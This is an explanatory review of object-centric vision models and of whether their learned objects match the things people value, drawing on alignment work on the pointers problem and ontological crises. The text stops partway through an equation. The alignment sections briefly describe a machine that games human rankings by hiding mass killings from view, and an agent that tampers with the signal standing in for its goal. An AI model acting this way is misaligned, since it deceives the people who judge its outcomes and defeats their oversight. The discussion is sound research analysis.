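# Object-centric representation learning: do machines divide the world into the objects people value?

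## What is an object-centric representation, and why might values depend on one?

Object-centric representation learning is a branch of machine learning that trains models to describe a scene as a set of separate objects. The model takes in an image or a video and produces an internal description in several parts, called an object-centric representation. Each part should contain the properties of one object, such as its shape, colour and position. The model usually trains on images without labels or outlines, so it has to learn by itself how to divide a scene into objects.

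Researchers hope that object-centric learning will produce models that keep working in unfamiliar surroundings and learn from fewer examples, and that it will improve our understanding of how people perceive objects. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) lists these among the field's hopes, but finds little evidence so far for some of the claimed benefits, including faster learning.

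How a machine divides a scene also matters because people state most of what they value in terms of particular entities, such as a child, a house or a wedding ring. If a machine divides the scene into different objects and is told to protect the ring, its description of the scene may contain nothing that corresponds to the ring.

A woman stands at a kitchen counter. In front of her are a mug that her late grandmother made and a factory copy that looks and feels identical. Some water has spilled on the counter, and a banknote lies next to it.

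### One vector or several slots

An ordinary neural network turns a picture of this kitchen into a vector, a long list of numbers describing the whole picture at once. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) explains how such a vector can record which properties are present but lose which object each belongs to, a failure known as the superposition catastrophe. Suppose that some of the numbers stand for colours and others for kinds of fruit. A picture of a red apple and a green pear switches on "red", "green", "apple" and "pear", and so does a picture of a green apple and a red pear. In the kitchen, the vector might record that paper and wetness are present but not whether the banknote is wet.

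A network could avoid this problem by learning separate features for each object, one set for apples and another for pears. But Greff and colleagues point out that the descriptions would then have no common format, so the network could no longer easily compare the colours of different objects.

The simplest remedy is to give the model slots, which are separate vectors each meant to hold the properties of one object. All the slots normally share a format. One might describe the woman, another the grandmother's mug, and another the copy. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026), a paper on models that predict how scenes change, still uses the term this way, for a small set of representations that each capture a distinct object or entity. Because the slots are interchangeable, none is reserved in advance for the woman, and the model needs a way to divide the scene among them. In Slot Attention,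 the best-known method, the slots compete for regions of the image.

The definition of an object remains unsettled. Greff and colleagues use the word for spoken words, categories and even goals as well as for physical bodies, and they concede that the notion depends on context and task. The notion is hard to formalise even for a tree, a hole or a river.

### What the images can and cannot settle

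The properties in a slot are latent variables, quantities that a model infers and does not directly observe. For example, the model infers the mug's shape and position from the light that the camera records.

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, turn this into mathematics by assuming a process that makes the images. A scene with K objects has K true slots, z₁ to z_K, each a list of M numbers. A function f, the generator, renders them as an image x:

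x = f(z₁, …, z_K)

The learner sees only x and has to work backwards to the slots.

In general, a learner cannot be sure of recovering the true latent variables behind a set of images. Suppose there are two, the height of a mug (a) and the brightness of a lamp (b). A learner could store a + b and a − b instead. With a suitably altered generator, these reproduce every image exactly, so more images would not reveal the difference. Brady and colleagues note that recovering the true variables is impossible without further assumptions about how the images arise.

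Identifiability is the property that the data and the stated assumptions together fix the latent variables up to a known, harmless ambiguity. For objects the relevant version is slot identifiability: each learned slot carries all the information about exactly one true object, up to reordering and an invertible recoding within the slot. In symbols, for every true slot k there is one learned slot j such that

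ẑ_j = h_k(z_k)

where ẑ_j is the content of the learned slot and h_k is a smooth function that one can run in reverse without loss. The learner may put the woman in slot 3 instead of slot 1, or store her height in inches instead of centimetres. It may not mix half of the woman with half of a mug. The "true" objects here are the ones in the assumed generator, which a theorist has written down. Whether a person would pick out the same ones is a further matter. Brady and colleagues themselves say that no definition of an object commands general agreement.

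### Masks, things and stuff

Much of the practical work on objects works with pixels. A segmentation mask is the set of pixels that a model assigns to one object, so a mask for the mug covers its visible part.

Some parts of a scene are hard to divide into objects. Computer vision distinguishes things, which have clear instances one can count (cups, dogs), from stuff, which does not (sky, grass, water). *COCO-Stuff* (2016), which presents about 164,000 labelled images, gathers the usual criteria for this distinction from earlier work. Things have characteristic shapes and sizes, unlike stuff. Part of a stuff region is also still the same stuff, as a piece of grass is still grass, whereas a wheel is not a car. A few classes can be either, depending on the image.

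*Panoptic Segmentation* (Kirillov, He and colleagues, 2018) built the division into a standard task. The model gives each pixel a class label and an instance number. Two pixels with the label "cup" and the same number belong to one cup. For stuff, the number has no effect and all pixels of a class in the image form a single instance, so two separate puddles on the kitchen counter would count as one stretch of water. Whoever creates the dataset chooses which classes are stuff. A benchmark of this kind therefore measures agreement with the dataset creators' decisions about what is countable, which may be sensible but are not determined by the images.

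### Values are about inferred things

John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values take latent variables, things inferred from sense data, as their inputs. He models a person as an agent that chooses actions to maximise expected utility, where utility is a number that scores how good a state of affairs is. The agent infers that the world contains trees, cars and other people, and its utility depends mostly on how these things actually are. The woman in the kitchen wants her grandmother's mug to be intact, and a convincing image of an intact mug would not satisfy her.

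Wentworth illustrates the danger with a machine that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low when its pictures show mass graves, usually through news reports, but they don't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The machine ends up favouring worlds in which mass killings stay out of the news.

The pointers problem is then to say which variables in the world, or in another agent's model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Sometimes nothing corresponds, as when a person values the happiness of ghosts. If a machine adopts the person's model, it inherits all its mistakes, but if it uses a better model, that model may contain no variable for the person's values to apply to. Observing behaviour is not enough to solve this problem, because behaviour depends only on people's estimates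 of the latent variables, and it does not show how much they value things their choices cannot affect, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet.

This argument concerns an idealised agent, and it establishes that a match can fail, but not that it usually does. Wentworth grants that even an alien could recognise the pattern that people call "tree", since examining one tree helps to predict others. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) later proved that, under certain conditions, one agent's latent variables must be a function of another's. We have to examine actual machines to learn how often the things people value have counterparts inside them. Object-centric models are a convenient place to start, because their variables are already grouped into units meant to represent objects.

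### When the machine changes its ontology

A match can also break later, because a capable agent will revise its ontology, the entities and properties it uses to model the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks what then happens to the agent's goals. Suppose an agent models the world with classical physics, and a programmer tells it to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal refers to something missing from its own model. Defining goals over the agent's inputs, which stay the same when its model changes, would avoid the crisis. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builders care about the world, and an agent may tamper with a signal that only stands in for it.

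De Blanc proposes translating states of the new ontology, O₁, into states of the old one, O₀. The original utility function U assigns a number to each state in O₀, and a map φ takes each state in O₁ to states in O₀. The new utility function is the composition U∘φ, which translates a new state into old terms and then applies U. If the map is uncertain, it can send a new state to several old ones with a probability for each, and the new state's utility is the probability-weighted average of theirs.

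Everything depends on choosing φ well, and de Blanc sets three requirements. The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that the names of the states make no difference. If the models have exactly the same structure, φ should match them up exactly. If they have nearly the same structure, φ should come close to such a matching. To make "close" precise, de Blanc works with models that have finitely many hidden states. For each action x, a matrix T₀ˣ or T₁ˣ gives the chances of moving between states in the old or new model, and a matrix A₀ or A₁ gives the chances of each sensor reading. A second map, φ⁻¹, translates from old to new, though it need not be a true inverse. A good pair of maps makes these approximations as accurate as possible, together with their counterparts in the other direction:

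T₁ˣ ≈ φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ  and  A₁ ≈ A₀ φ

The agent should be able to translate a state from its new model into the terms of its old one, predict an action's effect with the old model, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts. Both models should also predict the same sensor readings.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Then it learns that there are five cells. The best map from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old inner cells. Under U∘φ the right-hand cell has utility 1 and the rest have 0, which is the desired result. This example is easy because the goal is at an end of the corridor,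 where the two models agree. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell, the same map would have given the new middle cell a utility of about one half, and it is not obvious that this is right or what would make it right.

The rule that names make no difference also means that the method can fail to tell the original mug from the copy. Suppose that the woman's model distinguishes "original on the left, copy on the right" from the reverse, and that the mugs look alike and respond alike to every action. Swapping those two states in φ leaves every prediction unchanged, so the procedure has no grounds for choosing between the two maps, although she cares a great deal which one it picks. De Blanc presents the method as an ad hoc first attempt that requires too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change.

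### Three tests of a match

To judge whether a machine's object is the one a person has in mind, we can draw on philosophers' work on sortals, nouns such as "horse" or "book" that tell us what kind of thing something is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals* entry describes several jobs that a sortal may do, including singling a thing out, supporting a count, and fixing when something is the same thing as before. Individuation covers the first two. It means settling where one object ends and another begins, and so how many there are. For machines, these jobs suggest testing whether the machine's objects match the person's in boundaries, count, and identity over time.

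Boundaries are the easiest to check. Kirillov and colleagues compare a model's segment with a human annotator's by dividing the number of pixels in both by the number in either, and they accept a match when the result exceeds one half. If the mug fills 1,000 pixels and the model's segment covers 900 of them plus 100 pixels of the woman's hand, the score is 900/1,100, or about 0.82. Segments may not overlap in this task, so at most one can match the mug. The threshold is low enough that a segment missing the handle could easily pass.

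A score for one object can miss errors in how a model counts objects. A model might treat the two mugs as a single object or divide the woman into a face and a coat. If it does both, it can still report the right total. The number of objects in a scene also depends on what someone chooses to count. The same pile is one deck or fifty-two cards, an example that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. Even specifying the kind of thing to count may not be enough. The philosopher David Wiggins observed that the Pope's crown is made of crowns, so "how many crowns is he wearing?" has no definite answer.

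Whether an object at one time is the same object as one at a later time depends on its persistence conditions, which differ between kinds of object. A car survives new tyres and a new battery, but a garage does not survive if someone pulls it down and builds a treehouse from the planks. Appearance is an unreliable guide, as Greff and colleagues illustrate with the fairy-tale prince who becomes a frog. If someone switched the two mugs while the camera was off, a model could still outline both perfectly and count two mugs, yet mistake the factory copy for the grandmother's.

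There is evidence that people care about this from early childhood. Hood and Bloom, in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), used a conjuror's trick to convince young children that a machine could copy objects. The children were less willing to accept a duplicate of an object they were attached to than a duplicate of a favourite toy. Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014), in *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, asked 241 adults in the United States and India to imagine such a machine and to value an original and its exact copy on a scale up to 100. For a sweater that had belonged to President Kennedy, the American average was 79 for the original and 29 for the copy. The Indian averages were 60 and 49, which was not a statistically reliable difference, although a larger follow-up with a sweater from each respondent's favourite living celebrity did find one.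 For a moon rock, both groups clearly preferred the original. The adults were answering about an imaginary machine, and the size of their preference varied with the object and the culture. If a model loses track of which mug is which, how much the error matters therefore depends on whose mug it is. With the banknote the error may not matter at all, since the woman would probably accept another of the same value.

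## How do slot-based models divide a scene?

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the procedure that most object-centric models now use to divide an image. An encoder network first turns the image into feature vectors, one for each small patch. Each vector records roughly what its patch looks like and where it is. Slot Attention then sorts these vectors into K slots.

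### One round of Slot Attention

The model starts each slot as a random vector drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution, whose centre and spread it learns. The randomness is essential because slots that started out identical would keep receiving identical updates. Because all the slots share one distribution, none specialises in one kind of object, and a user can change the number of slots after training.

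Each round begins by comparing every patch with every slot. If xᵢ stands for the features of patch i and sⱼ for the current content of slot j, their match score is

Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D

where k and q are learned linear maps that put patches and slots into a common format of D numbers. The model then converts the scores for each patch into shares:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ)

The sum runs over the slots, so the shares of each patch add up to 1. Researchers call this competition, because one slot can gain a larger share of a patch only if others lose some of theirs. In ordinary attention, the sum would run over the patches instead, and all the slots could concentrate on the same mug.

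Each slot then takes a weighted mean of the patches, using its shares as weights:

uⱼ = Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ v(xᵢ) / Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ

where v is a third learned map.

Take an image with only three patches and two slots. Patches 1 and 2 show the grandmother's mug, and patch 3 shows the banknote. Suppose that the match scores with slots 1 and 2 are (2, 0) for each mug patch and (0, 2) for the banknote. Since e² is about 7.39, the better-matching slot gets 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88, of each patch, and the other slot gets 0.12. To keep the means simple, let v(x) be a single number that is 1 for mug and 0 for banknote:

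u₁ = (0.88 × 1 + 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 0) / (0.88 + 0.88 + 0.12) ≈ 0.94

u₂ = (0.12 × 1 + 0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 0) / (0.12 + 0.12 + 0.88) ≈ 0.21

Almost all of slot 1's content comes from the mug. Slot 2's content comes mostly from the banknote, but about a fifth still comes from the mug.

A small network called a gated recurrent unit blends this mean with the old slot in learned proportions, and a second small network adjusts the result. The next round then computes new scores from the updated slots. Locatello and colleagues trained with three rounds. In their visualisations, a slot could mix parts of several objects after the first round, but by the second the slots had begun to settle on individual objects.

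### From slots back to an image

To train all this without labels, the model has to rebuild its input from the slots. Akan (2025), in *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios*, sets out how the standard early decoder does so. It copies a slot's vector to every position of a grid, adds the coordinates of each position, and passes the grid through a small network. The network produces a picture x̂ⱼ of that slot's object and a mask mⱼ, which gives the slot's weight at each pixel. The masks of all the slots add up to 1 at every pixel, and the rebuilt image is the weighted sum

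x̂ = Σⱼ mⱼ x̂ⱼ

Training reduces the squared difference between the reconstructed image and the original. The masks are a by-product, but researchers usually treat them as the model's prediction of where the objects are.

This objective has no term for objects. When slots do come to represent objects, it is because each slot has limited capacity and the decoder draws each slot separately, so it is efficient for one slot to hold whatever tends to appear together. Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) note in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* that such models implicitly define objects as patterns that repeat across a dataset. By this definition, a mug is an object because mugs appear in many pictures against many backgrounds.

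Earlier models also rebuilt images from a set of object vectors, but they worked more slowly. IODINE (2019) started with a rough estimate of the objects, decoded it into an image, compared that image with the original pixel by pixel, and encoded a correction. It repeated these steps several times. MONet (2019) also needed repeated encoding and decoding. Slot Attention encodes the image once and repeats only the sorting step, which takes little compute. Training Slot Attention on a dataset of simple rendered shapes took Locatello and colleagues about 24 hours, compared with about seven days for IODINE on the same eight processors.

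### Scoring a division

The oldest of the usual scores is the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It considers every pair of pixels and asks whether the model and the annotator agree on putting the two pixels together or apart. If R is the proportion of pairs on which they agree, and E is the agreement that one would expect by chance, then

ARI = (R − E) / (1 − E)

so a random division scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Researchers mostly compute it on foreground pixels alone and call the result FG-ARI. A slot can therefore spill from the mug onto the counter at no cost.

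Mean best overlap (mBO) does penalise spilling. For each object the annotator outlined, it finds the model's mask with the highest overlap (shared pixels divided by combined pixels), then averages these overlaps. The instance version treats each cup as a separate target, while the class version treats all the cups in an image as one target.

Suppose the two mugs on the counter fill 1,000 pixels each, and one slot covers both of them exactly. The slot's overlap with either mug is 1,000/2,000, so the instance score for the mugs is 0.5, while the class score is a perfect 1. A third measure, mean intersection over union, matches each mask to only one object. If no other slot touches the mugs, one of them goes unmatched and scores 0, so the average falls to 0.25. The instance scores are the relevant ones for someone who cares which mug is which.

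Slot Attention scored very well on artificial scenes. Locatello and colleagues report an FG-ARI of 98.8 out of 100 on rendered scenes with up to six simple shapes, the same as IODINE's. On a dataset of flat, overlapping shapes, they report 91.3, compared with 76.7 for IODINE and 90.4 for MONet. The method did not depend entirely on colour, since it scored 98.5 on a greyscale version of the rendered scenes, but its score fell to 69.4 on white shapes against a black background. It also struggled with complicated textures and backgrounds, as Locatello and colleagues had expected.

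### From toy scenes to photographs

Seitzer and colleagues found that Slot Attention could not divide photographs into objects. On complex rendered scenes, it did about as well as a method that cuts the image into regular blocks regardless of its content. They suspected that the training target was the cause. A model can quickly reduce its pixel error by getting the colours roughly right, but colour rarely marks out an object in a photograph.

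DINOSAUR, a slot-based model, reconstructs an image's features instead of its pixels. The features come from DINO, a vision network that other researchers had trained without labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. DINO's features tend to be similar throughout an object, even where its colours vary. If h is the grid of DINO features for an image and y is the model's reconstruction of it from the slots, training minimises ‖y − h‖².

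Two of their experiments suggest that how the model divides an image depends mostly on what it is trained to reconstruct. When they gave the model DINO features as input but trained it to reconstruct pixels, it divided images into stripes. When they trained it to reconstruct DINO features instead, it found objects about as well with an encoder that had no pretraining as with a pretrained one.

The decoder also affects which objects a model finds. DINOSAUR can use a simple decoder, which decodes each slot separately, or a Transformer decoder, which generates the features one patch at a time, using all the slots for each patch. An earlier model, SLATE, used a Transformer decoder to rebuild a compressed code for the image. On Pascal VOC, a set of photographs that often show one large object, switching DINOSAUR from the simple decoder to the Transformer raised the class score from 40.9 to 51.2,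 but the instance score only from 39.5 to 44.0. Seitzer and colleagues found that the Transformer tends to put related things, such as several people, into one slot, while the simple decoder separates them better. The choice of decoder, which engineers make for other reasons, can therefore affect whether the model treats the two mugs as one object or two.

Other researchers use diffusion decoders, which start from noise and remove it step by step, guided by the slots. These decoders produce far more realistic images and let users edit a scene by adding or deleting a slot. Akan adapts a large pretrained image generator in this way and gives it a separate vector for background and style, so the slots don't have to encode them. *Slot-RAE* (2026) shows reconstructions of cluttered photographs with finer texture and sharper boundaries than those of two earlier diffusion models. But this realism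 has not generally made the masks more accurate. Bock, Schüßler and colleagues (2026) observe in *MUFASA* that most diffusion-based models still divide images less accurately than the best models that rebuild features.

The next table gives mBO on Pascal VOC and on COCO, whose photographs often contain many objects. SPOT (2024) builds on DINOSAUR by training a second model to reproduce the first model's masks. The QASA figures come from *QASA* (Ouyang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), and the rest come from Bock and colleagues.

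| Model | COCO, instance | COCO, class | VOC, instance | VOC, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, rebuilding pixels | 17.2 | 19.2 | 24.6 | 24.9 |
| SLATE | 29.1 | 33.6 | 35.9 | 41.5 |
| DINOSAUR | 31.6 | 39.7 | 44.0 | 51.2 |
| SPOT | 34.7 | 44.3 | 48.1 | 55.3 |
| QASA | 36.7 | 45.5 | 49.7 | 57.9 |
| SPOT with MUFASA | 34.8 | 45.5 | 51.3 | 59.8 |

Small differences between the last rows mean little, because Bock and colleagues take the better of two sets of masks for each model, while Ouyang and colleagues use only one set. *HSA* (2026), a model that divides a scene at several levels of detail, reaches 36.9 on COCO instances, but its training uses a small amount of supervision.

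These scores are much higher than those from 2020 but still far below the near-perfect scores on toy scenes. On average, the best mask for a COCO object has an overlap of about 0.37, well below the 0.5 that Kirillov and colleagues require for a match. Part of the shortfall comes from low resolution, since DINOSAUR's masks start as grids of 14 by 14 patches. The models also score higher on classes than on instances in every row, as expected if they often group similar things together.

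Object size also affects how these models divide a scene. When Seitzer and colleagues tested DINOSAUR on street scenes, it picked out the large cars in the foreground but grouped many small, distant objects with the houses. It scored 70.3 on FG-ARI, because large objects contribute more pixels to that metric, but only 19.4 on mBO, because every object counts equally there.

### How many slots?

Someone has to choose K, the number of slots, before training. DINOSAUR uses seven slots on COCO, where a photograph may contain dozens of objects, so some objects must share a slot. Seven is too many for a photograph of a single dog, and the model may put the dog's face in one slot and its body in another. Whoever sets K therefore answers part of Frege's question about the pack of cards before the model sees any picture. Seitzer and colleagues concede that a fixed number is often inappropriate, and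 Ouyang and colleagues show that the scores of both DINOSAUR and SPOT vary widely with K.

One remedy is to start with too many slots and join those that cover the same thing. Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, measure how far two slots overlap by comparing their shares of each patch. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the two slots' shares of patch i, the overlap is

Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ / Σᵢ (pᵢ + qᵢ − pᵢqᵢ)

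In the three-patch example, the overlap is about 0.12. If the two slots had instead each held 0.45 of each mug patch and 0.05 of the banknote, with a third slot holding the rest, the overlap would be about 0.27. The method finds the two slots that overlap most and merges them if their overlap exceeds a threshold estimated from the training data. The merged slot is an average of the two, weighted by how much of the image each covered. The process repeats until no pair exceeds the threshold.

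Adding slot merging to DINOSAUR raised its instance score on Pascal VOC from 44.0 to 47.8. Merging slots only after training gave 46.0, so about half of the gain came from training with merging in place. Switching off surplus slots without combining their contents did not change the class score. Chatzisavvas and colleagues also merged slots in a diffusion model that edits images. Before merging, deleting a slot could leave part of the object behind because other slots held the rest, but after merging, deleting the slot removed the whole object.

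The rule can miss slots that hold different parts of the same object. If one slot holds a mug's handle and another holds its body, and neither has much of a share in the other's patches, their overlap is close to zero and they stay separate. Merging also inflates FG-ARI. On one set of crowded artificial scenes, it raised the score from 32 to 64. Chatzisavvas and colleagues leave FG-ARI out of their main comparisons because lumping objects together can raise the score.

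QASA addresses the problem by selecting slots during training. On COCO it starts with 33 slots, one more than the largest number of masks in any image. Each slot gets a quality score, which is the proportion of its total attention that falls on patches it wins, meaning those where it has the largest share of attention. In the example, slot 1 wins both mug patches and scores 1.76/1.88, or 0.94. Slot 2 wins only the banknote and scores 0.88/1.12, or 0.79. QASA adds slots in order of quality until they account for 80% of the patches, skipping any slot that mostly repeats what the others already cover. Only the chosen slots contribute fully to the reconstruction. After training, all 33 slots compete for every patch, and those that win none are dropped.

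The same model scored 36.7 on COCO instances with the selection and 25.5 without it. The selected slots also contained more usable information. Ouyang and colleagues trained a small network to identify an object's class from its slot, and it chose correctly among 80 classes 60% of the time, compared with 47% for DINOSAUR's slots. On artificial scenes, where the number of objects differs less from what the designers expect, SPOT with a well-chosen K remained slightly ahead. Quality in this sense measures how decisively the model assigns a region to a slot, so a slot that covered only the mug's handle would still get the highest score.

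MUFASA keeps the number of slots fixed but improves what goes into them. Earlier models used only the last layer of the DINO network. Bock and colleagues instead run Slot Attention separately on each of the last four layers, match the slots that cover the same region, and combine them. In one photograph, one of these layers put a dog and a person in the same slot. Later layers separated them but included bits of background, and the combined version gave each a fairly clean slot. Several people in a picture still tend to share a slot, which Bock and colleagues regard as a general problem of object-centric models.

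*HSA* suggests another solution: using both coarse and fine slots instead of looking for a single right number. The fine slots should nest inside the coarse ones, so a model could in principle represent both the pack and the cards. A person or another program would still have to decide which level suits the task.

### Grouping without learning

Locatello and colleagues noticed from the start that Slot Attention resembles k-means, a clustering method that long predates deep learning. K-means places k centres among a set of data points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps. In the soft version, a point can belong partly to several centres. Slots behave much like these centres, but Slot Attention adds learned maps and updates to the process.

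Joy, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics*, tested how much those learned parts contribute by removing them. In their simplified slot attention, the slot is just the weighted mean of the raw features:

sⱼ ← Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ xᵢ / Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ,  with  Aᵢⱼ = exp(β sⱼ·xᵢ) / Σₗ exp(β sₗ·xᵢ)

The number β sets how sharply the shares favour the best match. This rule differs from soft k-means only in measuring similarity by the dot product instead of by distance. If all the vectors have length 1, the two rules give the same shares for suitable values of β.

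Joy and colleagues compared this simplified version with ordinary Slot Attention and several clustering methods on Pascal VOC, using the same system for each, with six slots, DINO features and a simple trained decoder. When masks came from the assignment of patches to slots, ordinary Slot Attention scored 38.3 on instances and 40.8 on classes, while the simplified version scored 37.4 and 40.9. Soft k-means scored 33.5 on instances and standard k-means 30.5. When masks came from the decoder, ordinary Slot Attention led the simplified version by more, 35.3 to 32.2, so the learned parts seem to make the slots easier to decode.

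When Joy and colleagues replaced the weighted mean with a plain sum, slots with small shares shrank towards zero and dropped out. In one picture, only the slots for a cat and the background were left. This collapsed version got the highest FG-ARI of all, 0.50 against 0.19 for ordinary Slot Attention, which is another reason to distrust that score.

The simplified grouping step has nothing to train, so training the decoder cannot have affected how it divides a scene. Its divisions come from the DINO features, the similarity rule, the choice of six slots and the random start. At least in this setting, then, most of what looks like object discovery by Slot Attention is the clustering of patches whose DINO features are already similar. Seitzer and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2022, when plain k-means on DINO features beat SLATE on photographs.

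The experiment covers one dataset and one pretrained network, and the best models in the table score more than ten points higher on the same photographs, so their training evidently adds something. But they also build on DINO's features and tend to group similar things as one object. Similarity is an awkward basis for dividing the kitchen counter, because the patches of the grandmother's mug resemble those of the copy more than anything else in the picture. The main reason to separate the mugs is the information about position that the features also carry.

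## Do large vision models find objects without slots?

If clustering DINO's features accounts for much of what Slot Attention does, slots may be unnecessary. A separate program could cut the objects out of an image before a network describes them, or the features of an ordinary vision network may already contain enough information about which patches belong together.

### Cutting the objects out first

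Rubinstein and colleagues argue that general segmentation models, which outline the things in a picture without naming them, already separate objects better than slot-based models do. They compared two segmentation models with slot-based ones on artificial scenes of 11 to 23 scanned objects. FT-DINOSAUR, a fine-tuned version of the slot-based model DINOSAUR, scored 29.9 on mean best overlap. High-Quality Entity Segmentation (HQES) scored 63.8 and the Segment Anything Model (SAM) scored 69.7, although neither was trained on such scenes.

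The segmentation models, however, were trained on images with outlines, about 151,000 for HQES and 11 million for SAM. Yu, Darrell and Wang (2025) point out in *UnSAMv2* that SAM's training ties its notion of an object to the annotators' judgments. Its success is evidence that a network can learn to copy human divisions, but not that it would arrive at them from images alone. Rubinstein and colleagues see no reason to insist on learning without labels, and they note that infants also learn from motion and depth. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026), which likewise starts from ready-made masks, reports that no model has yet learned from scratch both to divide natural photographs into objects and to represent those objects.

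A mask only outlines an object, so Rubinstein and colleagues also built OCCAM (Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks), a test that turns masks into descriptions of objects. For each mask, the program paints everything outside it grey, crops the picture to what is left, enlarges it and passes it to CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP produces a separate vector for each object, with almost no trace of its surroundings. The program then picks the vector that seems to belong to the main object and classifies it.

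Some photographs in the Waterbirds dataset have misleading backgrounds, with water birds on land or land birds on water. CLIP alone classified 83.6% of the birds correctly in its hardest combination of bird and background. OCCAM raised this to 92.1% with masks from FT-DINOSAUR and 96.0% with masks from HQES.

To get these figures, the program looked up the correct label for each image and chose the mask that made CLIP most confident in that label. Rubinstein and colleagues use this to measure the quality of the masks, and don't propose it as a practical method. Without the label, the program chose the mask on which five versions of CLIP were least uncertain on average, and the Waterbirds score with HQES masks fell to 86.8%. On ImageNet-9, another set with altered backgrounds, the score fell to 88.6%, below the 91.9% CLIP scored without masks.

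Choosing the right mask is therefore still a problem, and it would be harder in the kitchen. A program that looks for the main object in the picture would probably choose the woman, but the object that matters might be her grandmother's mug.

### Same-object information inside a network

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, asked whether a network needs outside help to group patches. A vision transformer updates the vector for each image patch over many layers, using information from the other patches, and no part of its design is specifically for objects.

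To see whether the vectors nevertheless record which patches share an object, Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a finished network's vectors without changing the network. For two patches with vectors x and y, it computes

p(same object) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

The learned matrices W₁ and W₂ shorten each vector, and the product measures how well the shortened vectors match. The constant b is also learned, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The correct answers came from outlines people drew around objects in ADE20K, a collection of labelled photographs. Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. On a large version of DINOv2, a successor to DINO, the probe was right 90.2% of the time.

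The probe also did better than one that first assigned each patch to a class, such as car or dog, and then compared the classes. This suggests that the network distinguishes individual objects as well as kinds of object. Li and colleagues examined a picture of two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers the probe could tell the cars apart, but in the later layers it increasingly treated them as one object. They suggest that the network discards information about position once it is no longer needed. This may be one reason slot-based models, most of which use only the last layer, tend to put similar objects in the same slot.

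Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the signal. They took the part of each patch's vector that the probe reads and shuffled these parts among the patches of an image. The score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2, and the score for labelling regions by class fell from 44.1 to 39.2. The network also did worse at its original training task. When they instead gave every patch of an object that object's average signal, the score for outlining individual objects rose to 37.0.

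Li and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the same-object signal causes better performance, because their experiment assumes that the probe cleanly separates this signal from everything else in the vector. If it doesn't, shuffling would damage other information too. They also tested the signal's usefulness only on segmentation, not on tasks such as visual reasoning.

Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, put nearly the same question to 72 students. Each student saw two dots on a photograph and judged whether they were on the same object. The students' answers matched the annotations 90% of the time. A small network given DINOv3's features at the two dots matched the annotations 91.9% of the time. But the researchers had removed the photographs in which it was unclear which object they meant, so we can learn little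 from this result about cases where people themselves might disagree.

The next table shows accuracy, in per cent, for the large networks in the first experiment and the medium-sized networks in the second. Guessing would give 72.6 in the first and 50 in the second.

| Network | Training | Same-object probe | Two-dot task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | images without labels | – | 91.9 |
| DINOv2 | images without labels | 90.2 | 89.0 |
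| DINO | images without labels | – | 76.5 |
| Supervised transformer | images with class labels | 84.2 | 72.2 |
| CLIP | images with captions | 82.9 | – |
| MAE | filling in hidden patches | 76.3 | 80.7 |

DINOv2 does well in both columns. MAE barely beats guessing in the first column but easily beats the supervised network in the second. The networks, photographs and classifiers all differed, so it is hard to tell why.

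How the features are read can even reverse the ranking of models. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, grouped patches directly by the similarity of their features, with no trained classifier, and found that DINOv2 and DINOv3 did far worse than the original DINO. The newer networks add a smooth pattern to the features of any image, even random noise. In one version of DINOv3, 2% of the directions in feature space accounted for 65% of the variation between patches, so the pattern affected the grouping more than the objects did. Lin and colleagues measured the pattern on noise and scaled it down. This raised the proportion of photographs in which the method located an object from 42.5% to 68.1% without further training, which shows that the features already contained information about objects that the simple comparison had missed.

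### How far the signal reaches

High accuracy on pairs of patches can also be misleading, because two patches of the same object usually lie close together. A probe can do well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, therefore measured how the probe's answer changes with the distance d between two patches that do belong to the same object. The probability it gives to "same object" roughly follows

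P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

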